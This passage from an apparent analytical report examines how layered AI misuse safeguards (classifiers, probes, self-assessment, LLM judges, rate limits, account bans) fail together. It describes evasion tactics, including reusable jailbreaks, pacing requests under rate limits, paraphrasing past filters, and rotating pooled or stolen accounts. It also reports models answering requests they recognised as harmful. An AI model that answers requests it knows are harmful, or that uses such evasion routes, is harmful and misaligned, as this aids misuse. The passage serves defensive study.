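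The probe and the external classifiers take different inputs but could still make the same errors. Both were trained on the same exchanges, and the probe's labels came from another classifier of the same family, so a mistake in the constitution or the labels could affect both. The 7,000 attacks were also a fixed set that nobody had designed to defeat this particular pair.

### The complete system under attack

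In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. The decision on those exchanges uses a weighted average of two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the external classifier's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. The table compares it with the three earlier designs.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
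|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final safeguards clearly save computation, using about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says they add roughly 1% to the model's total. How much they reduce refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

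The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the cascade's rate of vulnerabilities, testers would find one or none in 198,000 queries almost half the time, so the final system may be no harder to break than the cascade. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Even if every query were an independent attempt, chance alone would produce a gap that large in favor of the newer designs about one time in 20, and the queries were not independent. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between campaigns.

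No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cascade either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Such tools have since improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The 1,736 hours of human effort therefore provide less assurance than they did in January.

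An attacker who gets through may still receive much worse help, which is a benefit of the safeguards that success rates don't measure. Two attacks of the kind that got past the 2025 design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. But the drop differed a lot between the two attacks, and a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

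All the layers also run on shared software. In the 2025 red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger failure, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the flagged conversations. A model that Anthropic later used to check the transcripts marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, a fault like this that disabled every layer for one exchange in 1,000 would leave about one attack in 1,000 unfiltered, however independent the filters' own errors are.

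### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described another layer, which covers misuse far beyond weapons. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the conversation and explain its assessment in one sentence. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so no model has to process it again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computing at under 2%.

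On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both miss. Claude learned the task from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) notes that it could inherit that model's blind spots. But it seems to have learned more than a list of forbidden topics, since self-assessment still caught more than 80% of fraud cases after Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data.

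A 1% false-positive rate is 20 times the final classifier system's refusal rate and far too high for automatic refusals. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Self-assessment also did poorly as a live block, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can learn from refusals which attempts fail and keep adjusting. Anthropic therefore keeps the flags hidden, groups them by customer every night, and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team, which can ban them.

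Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one investigation, according to 凤凰网, it caught more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to automate online scams. These cases show that self-assessment doesn't simply duplicate the other layers, but measuring how independent its errors are would also require a count of the attacks that every layer missed. Some of the cases may have escaped the other methods only because no other classifier covered that kind of harm.

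The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the same model answers the request and judges the exchange. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external classifier may understand less, but it has not been persuaded by whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If the attacker convinced the main model that the request was innocent, its self-assessment will probably repeat the mistake, but if the model recognised the harm and answered anyway, the self-assessment can still catch the case. The second kind of failure has been common. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

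Like self-assessment, the probe depends on the protected model's understanding, so combining them gives less diversity than two independent layers would. An external classifier is still better protection against requests that the main model misunderstands. Self-assessment can strengthen that classifier too, since Zhang and colleagues have used its findings to improve their other classifiers. Comparing the layers' miss rates on a single day would not measure that benefit.

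## Two experiments on whether layers miss the same attacks

A tester can find out whether two layers miss the same attacks by running the same harmful cases through both, then counting the cases each one misses and the cases both miss. Two experiments in 2026 produced such counts. One tested text-matching rules and language models that check what an AI agent is about to do. The other tested attacks on seven safeguards around two older open-weight models.

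Suppose two layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same harmful cases. Their joint miss rate is

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The first term is the independence baseline, and the second is the penalty for misses that coincide.

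Correlation between misses matters most when the layers are good. With a correlation of 0.4, if two layers each miss half of all attacks, 35% of attacks get past both, compared with 25% if the misses were independent. If each layer misses only 1%, 0.41% get past both, about 40 times the 0.01% expected under independence.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Two layers' misses can be correlated even if the layers share no code, training data or designer, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this idea for software that several teams write separately for the same task, where a difficult input tends to make every team's program fail.

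Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the mathematics, which applies equally to filters. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a layer misses a particular attack. Even if two such layers fail independently on each individual attack, the share of all attacks that both miss is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if all attacks are equally hard. Suppose each layer misses 70% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 4% of the rest, which is 10.6% overall. If the layers' misses were independent, 1.1% of attacks would get past both, but in this example 5.0% do. An attack that gets past the first layer is probably one of the hard ones, so the second layer misses it about half the time.

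A second layer can still help when its failures are correlated with those of the first. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that combined three versions by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

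Layers that find different attacks difficult can do better still. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. If detectors A and B have average miss rates $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, their joint miss rate is

$$Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is negative if attacks hard for one detector tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose a different tenth of attacks is hard for each layer. Each layer still misses 10.6% of attacks, but together they miss only 0.7%, which is less than they would miss if their misses were independent.

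These averages apply to a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers choose what to send. If they learn which attacks are hard to catch and send only those, 49% of attempts get past both layers when the layers have the same hard tenth. When the hard tenths differ, 2.8% get past both, whichever of the two tenths the attackers choose.

### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

AI agents can do damage with a single command, for example by deleting a company's database, so developers add layers that check each action before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five such layers on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

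One layer is a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The older Opus 4.8 answered nearly half of the batches meant for Opus 5. A dangerous action gets through only if every layer misses it.

The table also counts an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human reviewer. By this count, GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions, too few for a reliable comparison, so the table leaves it out.

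| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
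| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Of those 59, Sonnet caught 10, Haiku caught 30 and the rules caught 52. Yet the rules are less accurate than Haiku when each works alone.

The last column shows how many independent layers a pair is worth. Yang defines the number of multiplication-equivalent layers as

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

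where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so $g$ is 10.5% and

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105} \approx 1.3.$$

The second judge is worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, $g$ is 11.9%, and the measured joint miss rate, 7 actions in 560, gives

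$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.1.$$

The rules therefore add about as much as a fully independent layer would. If they had missed everything that Opus missed, the result would have been 1.06 rather than 1, because the two layers have different miss rates.

Even the best of these pairs is sub-additive, as any pair of such strong layers must be.

One possible reason the pairs differ is that judges and rules fail on different actions. A judge may accept a plausible explanation for a dangerous command, while a rule matches the command whatever the explanation. But a judge can recognise dangers that no rule covers.

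Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of test actions. Pairing it with another judge was worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, only slightly more than pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules was worth 1.84 layers.

Panels of judges on other tasks show a similar overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges, based on an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges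 were worth 3.5, and shared errors remained across different model families, prompt styles and training runs. These figures are not directly comparable with Yang's because the measures differ.

### Accuracy alone does not predict what a layer adds

A developer who picks a fourth layer by its accuracy alone can choose the wrong one, as Yang's results show. If a referral to a human reviewer now counts as a miss, the three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 stopped 13 of the 32, and adding the rules stopped 28. Yet on the same count GPT-5.5 is more accurate by itself, missing 9.8% of dangerous actions compared with 13.9% for the rules.

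Improving a layer can also fail to improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they added nothing to any stack of three judges, because at least one judge in each stack already caught everything that the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

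How much GPT-5.5 contributes depends on whether human reviewers act on its referrals. It referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if they stop none. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

Miss rates also vary between versions of a judge. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, but when Yang repeated the test with different versions, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The two kinds of pair still differed in the repeat. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and pairs with the rules 1.88 to 2.18. Correlations measured on one version of a judge may therefore carry over to other versions better than its miss rate does.

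### How far the result for rules extends

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that they are independent. An odds ratio of 1 would mean independence, and the 90% interval for the rules and Opus runs from 0.37 to 1.79. This range includes both a moderate tendency to miss different actions and a moderate tendency to miss the same ones.

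The test actions also favoured the rules. Yang developed the rule layer, and all three sets of actions came from the same project. The project's developers had tuned the rules on one set and patched gaps they found while writing another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those two sets, but 53% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for. A layer that misses half of all attacks can still make errors independent of the other layer's, but it would only halve the number of attacks that get past that layer.

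Every layer missed most of the dangerous code that came from another research team. When rules were paired with a judge, the cases they missed were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, but these pairs still did better than pairs of judges.

The most important limitation for misuse is that the actions were a fixed set, so no attacker adapted to the layers. Yang warns that someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches. That attacker would have to get past only the judges.

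### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards against an automated attack that did adapt. They used two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna 7B, which refuses relatively little, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more. The seven safeguards were:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text;
- two probes, which read different layers of the protected model;
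- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters;
- an added instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests;
- a voting method that runs several altered copies of a request and returns an answer from the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used the attack to try to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer, which they call behaviours. They repeated it three times against each safeguard and against the model with no safeguard. They argue that people often confuse three quantities when asking whether layers fail together.

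The first question is whether an attacker who works on each layer separately can get the same behaviours past both. Two layers can share a vulnerable behaviour without sharing a vulnerable input, because the prompt that defeats one might not defeat the other. The second question is whether both layers miss the same input, and the formula for the joint miss rate depends on this. The third is how often an attacker defeats the full stack of layers, which is what matters to a developer.

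On Vicuna, the correlation between safeguards across behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard classifier. As a control, two runs of the attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.03, far less than the variation between runs, so these correlations are not good evidence of shared weaknesses.

Most of the correlation on Vicuna arose because the model gives some kinds of harmful answer much more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack produced each behaviour with no safeguard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. These differences between behaviours explained 71% of the correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2.

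Other estimates of difficulty's role vary just as much. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how one measures it and counts referrals. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and the questions that divide people may not be the ones that mislead models. Difficulty clearly contributes to shared failures, but no single percentage applies to all stacks.

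Alotaibi and Ahmed next ran the same 800 prompts from the attack through every safeguard on Vicuna. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard classifier blocked 786. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards are both inactive, not that they share a blind spot.

A high block rate can be equally misleading. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but had almost no effect on the number of successful attacks, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

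Against Vicuna with no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. All seven safeguards together reduced this to 2%, but the guard classifier alone reduced it to 3%, so the other six added little. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested those six together without the guard, and the attack succeeded on 57% of behaviours. The expected figure from testing the six separately was 47%, the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeded against every one of them.

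Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation between attack runs probably explains much of it. When a run fails by chance, the safeguard looks effective. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula for joint misses predicts that two runs with no safeguard would both succeed on only 67% of behaviours. The method would therefore predict 7 percentage points of protection even with no safeguard in place. Three of the four pairs they tested fit this explanation closely, with predicted success rates of 65% to 67% and measured rates of 72% to 76%. Multiplying or intersecting separate test results is unreliable whichever explanation is right, but the gap is only weak evidence that safeguards undermine each other.

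### Did the six weak safeguards exceed the sum of their effects?

The results without the guard classifier can be compared with the additive baseline. Tested separately, the six safeguards changed the attack's success rate by amounts that add up to a reduction of about 10 percentage points, nearly all of it from the voting method. Together they reduced it by 17 points, from 74% to 57%, so at face value the stack is super-additive.

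This result is sensitive to the 74% figure for the unprotected model, which is probably too low because the attack started from prompts that already worked on that model and then searched further against each safeguard. Raising the figure by one point would add one point to the stack's effect but six points to the sum of the separate effects. An increase of about 1.4 points would erase the stack's excess over that sum.

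The other results give little reason to expect super-additivity. None of the four pairs on Vicuna did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours against all six safeguards together, compared with 5.3% against the best single one.

### A second attack changes the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Vicuna with a different kind of automated attack. This attack made about one-thirtieth as many attempts and was much less successful against most safeguards, though not against the guard classifier.

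| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

The guard classifier appeared to be the only safeguard worth keeping against the first attack. It barely helped against the second, where the instruction to refuse prevented about two-thirds of successes. A developer who tested only the first attack would have discarded the instruction.

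Attackers can choose whichever method works better, so the two attacks are alternative routes to the same harm. The better attack succeeds 19% of the time against the guard alone and 75% against the instruction alone, so the instruction appears worthless. If the guard and instruction together stop each attack as well as the more effective of the two does alone, the better attack succeeds at most 7% of the time. Using both would then lower the attacker's best success rate by at least 67 points, compared with 54 for the sum of their separate effects.

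Nobody has tested that pair against the second attack, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how a stack of imperfect safeguards could be super-additive even if no pair is super-additive against any single attack.

### False refusals accumulate too

If any layer can refuse a request, every added layer can also refuse harmless ones. When layers $1$ to $n$ refuse shares $f_1$ to $f_n$ of harmless requests independently of each other, the stack refuses

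$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n).$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no safeguard. With one safeguard, it refused between 8% (with the text filters) and 39% (with the instruction to refuse). For 60% of the requests, at least one of the seven versions refused. Based on these separate tests, the predicted refusal rate for the full stack was also 60%, but the stack refused 83%.

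The safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless requests, so the predicted refusal rate was 60%, below the 81% expected if their refusals were independent. Combining the safeguards cancelled the benefit of this overlap, because the stack also refused 23 requests that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. Perhaps the instruction and the voting method change how the model answers, which changes what the probes read. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

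Overlapping misses let more attacks through, but overlapping false refusals reduce the burden on legitimate users. In part of Yang's test, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these were the same, so together they flagged 28 instead of 34. The rules shared at most one false alarm with any of the other four judges. Pairing the rules with one of those four prevents the most misses but keeps nearly all of both layers' false alarms.

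Alotaibi and Ahmed got the 83% figure using requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so it does not predict the rate for ordinary users. One probe that they had set to block about 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of these requests. But legitimate biologists and security researchers send many such requests, so many of the wrongly blocked requests would be theirs.

A fair test of a stack would hold the total rate of false refusals constant, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they combined a probe with a classifier. Otherwise, some of the benefit of a second layer may come from refusing more requests. A single layer with a stricter threshold might reduce misuse as much, with the same rate of false refusals. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed made that comparison.

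### Relevance to deployed frontier systems

Yang used judges from recent frontier models but no adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, but they protected small models from 2023, and several of their safeguards did almost nothing against those attackers. They also tested only single exchanges, so their results do not cover attacks that develop over a long conversation.

Language models used as judges make many of the same mistakes, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. It appears on several tasks and across several companies' models, including recent ones. A developer should therefore expect much less from a second similar classifier than they would predict by multiplying the two miss rates. The evidence that a different kind of layer solves the problem is weaker, because it comes mainly from one set of rules, and an attacker who can probe a deployed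 system may learn to avoid them.

The methods also become less informative as safeguards improve. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded in none of 300 attempts against the full stack. That is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and there were no joint misses to estimate a correlation from. Frontier systems are harder to defeat, so they need much larger tests.

Some developers already have enough attacks to test whether two layers miss the same ones. In a test the size of Cunningham and colleagues', with 7,000 attacks, two layers that each miss 1.4% would both miss only a few attacks if their misses were independent, but about 43 if their misses were as correlated as those of Haiku and Opus. A developer could show which is the case by publishing how many attacks each layer misses and how many both miss. The result would apply only to that collection of attacks, so testers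 would still have to attack the assembled system to estimate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

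## Classifiers with account bans and rate limits

A blocked attacker can usually reword the request and try again, so a classifier's miss rate on single requests is a poor measure of how long it holds up against one determined user. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that skilled attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have only a 6.7% chance of success.

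Rate limits slow down retries, and an account ban ends them, at least on that account. But neither measure distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so a ban depends on something else, usually a classifier, to identify the account.

### A model of retries

This illustration uses invented numbers. An attacker wants one harmful answer, which the AI model would give at once without a classifier. With the classifier, each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$, independently of the others. A failed attempt raises a flag with probability $f = 0.5$, and a flag closes the account immediately.

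Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, a 49% chance of ending in a ban, and a 49% chance of failing unnoticed. After an unnoticed failure the attacker is back where they started and can try again, so only the other two outcomes matter. The chance of success before a ban is

$$s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.49} \approx 3.9\%.$$

On average, the attacker needs $1/s$, or about 26, accounts for the first success. The average number of attempts is still 50, as it would be without bans, because bans don't change the chance that an attempt works. But 49 of those attempts fail, and half of the failures get an account banned, so the attacker has to keep replacing accounts.

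The table shows the chance that an attacker with a single account eventually gets the answer.

| Safeguards | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Bans only | 100% |
| Limit of 100 attempts only | 100% |
| Classifier only | 100% |
| Classifier and limit of 100 attempts | 87% |
| Classifier and bans | 3.9% |

The classifier alone averts no harm because the attacker can keep trying, and the ban alone averts none because nothing raises a flag to trigger it. Both the additive and the independence baselines therefore predict that the pair will avert nothing. But the pair averts 96% of the harm, all of it from the interaction, because the classifier raises the flags that trigger bans, much as HIV testing identifies the people who need ART.

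The limit of 100 attempts helps much less, and 87% understates the chance of success because it applies only to a permanent limit. A rate limit resets, so at 100 attempts a day, the chance rises to 98% by the end of the second day.

The size of the interaction depends on which outcome is measured. The share of attempts that succeed is 2% with or without bans, so bans show no benefit on that measure. The size of the interaction also depends on how many accounts the attacker has. Against the classifier and bans together, an attacker with ten accounts has a 33% chance of success, and an attacker with 100 has a 98% chance. If accounts are free and unlimited, the attacker always succeeds eventually and the super-additivity disappears.

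Retries may also help attackers less than they do in the model. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works on 20% of attempts, and the other nine have no working method. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but only 10% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, and immediate bans lower that to 3.3%. Bans then reduce the share of attackers who succeed by about 7 percentage points instead of 83, because most of the attackers they stop would have failed anyway.

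### When bans come late

Real bans are often slower than this. Anthropic's self-assessment system, for example, processes its flags only once a night.

Suppose the developer bans flagged accounts at midnight. With no rate limit, an attacker's software can make thousands of attempts before then, so the attacker almost certainly succeeds before the ban. A limit of 100 attempts a day still leaves an 87% chance of success. A limit of ten a day lowers it to 18%, because nearly every account that fails on the first day has been flagged by midnight. Without bans, the limit of ten would only delay the attacker by a few days. Rate limits can therefore be super-additive with slow bans, because they give the developer time to act.

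This protection fails when the attacker uses many accounts at once. With 26 accounts and ten attempts on each, the attacker gets 260 attempts before the first midnight and has a 99.5% chance of success. A limit of ten requests a day would also make the service useless to most paying customers, so a developer could impose it only on accounts that already look suspicious.

### An experiment with each defence switched on

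In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a refusal filter and a set of usage controls separately, and then as part of a larger stack. The targets were small programs that imitate an AI service and contain deliberate weaknesses. An automated scanner attacked each target with 17 kinds of probe and counted every response that revealed a weakness.

The refusal filter searches requests for eight patterns typical of known jailbreaks. The usage controls cap the length of answers, allow only one model, and limit each internet address to five requests per second. The full stack combines all of these, requires a login to use the service's tools, and removes passwords and personal data from the text.

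| Weakness | No defences | Refusal filter | Usage controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to tools without a login | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of computing resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Only the full stack blocked access to the tools, but it was also the only target that required a login to use them. The login alone would presumably have worked just as well, so the result reflects the lack of a login on the other targets rather than synergy between safeguards.

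The refusal filter removed 15 of the 40 findings, and the usage controls removed 34. These add up to 49, more than the total, so the two safeguards are sub-additive by this measure. Without the login, the two together would probably have left the same six findings as the usage controls alone.

Much of the usage controls' apparent success came from the rate limit. The scanner sent its probes in quick succession, and the target rejected all but the first five each second. The probes for sensitive information needed several steps and never reached the last one, so the scanner found no disclosure even though nothing else on that target prevented it. The rate limit hid the jailbreaks and the leaked instructions in the same way. Maiorano warns that a company that later lifted the limit, perhaps for its best customers, would expose a weakness it didn't know it had.

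In a separate test with 60 attacks, the usage controls and the full stack each blocked 98% to 100% of requests sent at full speed. When the tester stayed under five requests per second, the usage controls blocked none of the attacks and the full stack blocked six. An attacker needs little patience to do this, since sending 60 requests at that pace takes a little over 12 seconds.

Retrying with different wording also worked. The filter caught 10% of the original attacks but only 2% of 300 paraphrases. An account ban based on this filter's flags would rarely trigger.

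The experiment can't show whether a rate limit strengthens a filter by restricting retries, as it does in the model above. Maiorano notes that measuring such interactions would take a full factorial design. The study also had no account bans, and its targets were much simpler than a real AI service.

### Cheap, shared and stolen accounts

The retry model assumes that losing an account sets an attacker back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows how organised attackers avoid that setback.

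The largest pools of accounts were used for illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects answers from another company's model to train its own. Anthropic attributes the biggest campaign to Alibaba, which it says used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. By comparison, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. At the rates in the retry model, 5,000 accounts would yield about 200 successful answers, even with immediate bans.

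Large pools of accounts also defeat rate limits. Anthropic found that in another campaign, the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, far below any limit that ordinary customers would accept.

Some accounts have many users. One account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning such an account cuts off all the reseller's customers, but any of them can buy access from another reseller. The reseller, not the person misusing the model, bears the cost of replacing the account.

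Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Revoking a key stops the thief from using it but also interrupts service for a customer who did nothing wrong.

Bans can also fail because the attacker keeps what they learned. Suppose a project needs three harmful answers. If the attacker had to get all three from one account, the chance of success with each account would be about 0.006%, and the project would take some 16,600 accounts on average. But answers are easy to save, and an attacker who carries them over to the next account needs only about 75 accounts. One Chinese-speaking group in the report kept files of targets, stolen passwords and instructions so that each session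 could pick up where an earlier one stopped. These files would work equally well from a new account.

A reusable jailbreak does even more damage, because it removes the need for retries. Suppose the attacker finds a method that works 90% of the time. Failures become rare, and so do flags. The average number of harmful answers per account before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)f} = \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 0.5} = 18,$$

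compared with about 0.04 when $p$ is 0.02. The classifier's weakness has disabled the ban as well. Checking successful answers afterwards would restore part of the protection. If a separate monitor flagged 10% of them and each flag closed the account, the average would fall from 18 answers to about six.

Anthropic describes an AI lab that attacked in this way. The lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its private reasoning. Nearly all of them failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. If half of the failures had each led to a ban, the lab would have lost almost 6,000 accounts during the test. Bans and their speed therefore matter most while an attacker is searching for a jailbreak.

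### After a ban

A case from May 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of combining a classifier with bans. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block also prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the traffic's origin.

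Investigators would probably not have found the platform without the blocked request, so the classifier enabled the ban in this case. But the operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The platform's software included a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude.

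This rerouting weakens the ban as well as the classifier, because a request that never reaches Claude can't raise a flag there. In the retry model, the average number of accounts needed is $1 + 49f$. If attackers learn to avoid most flags and $f$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, that number drops from about 26 to about 3.5.

One remedy is to ban linked accounts together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them individually. If each flag exposed ten linked accounts, the attacker in the retry model would need about 255 accounts for one success instead of 26. The benefit depends on finding the links, which requires examining multiple accounts together.

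### Detecting misuse across many requests

A campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. Suppose each request raises a detector's score by 0.2 standard deviations. A single request is then almost impossible to tell from ordinary traffic. But if the random variation is independent across requests, the average over 400 requests varies only one-twentieth as much, and the campaign stands out by four standard deviations. If the attacker spreads the 400 requests evenly over 100 accounts, each account stands out by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the detector can detect the pattern only by linking the accounts.

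Finding such patterns requires stored data, but many business customers had arranged for zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models and began keeping data for 30 days. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is a jailbreaking method that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, as in the retry model. The chikungunya platform is another reason to keep data, since it had used a service with zero data retention to hide its content.

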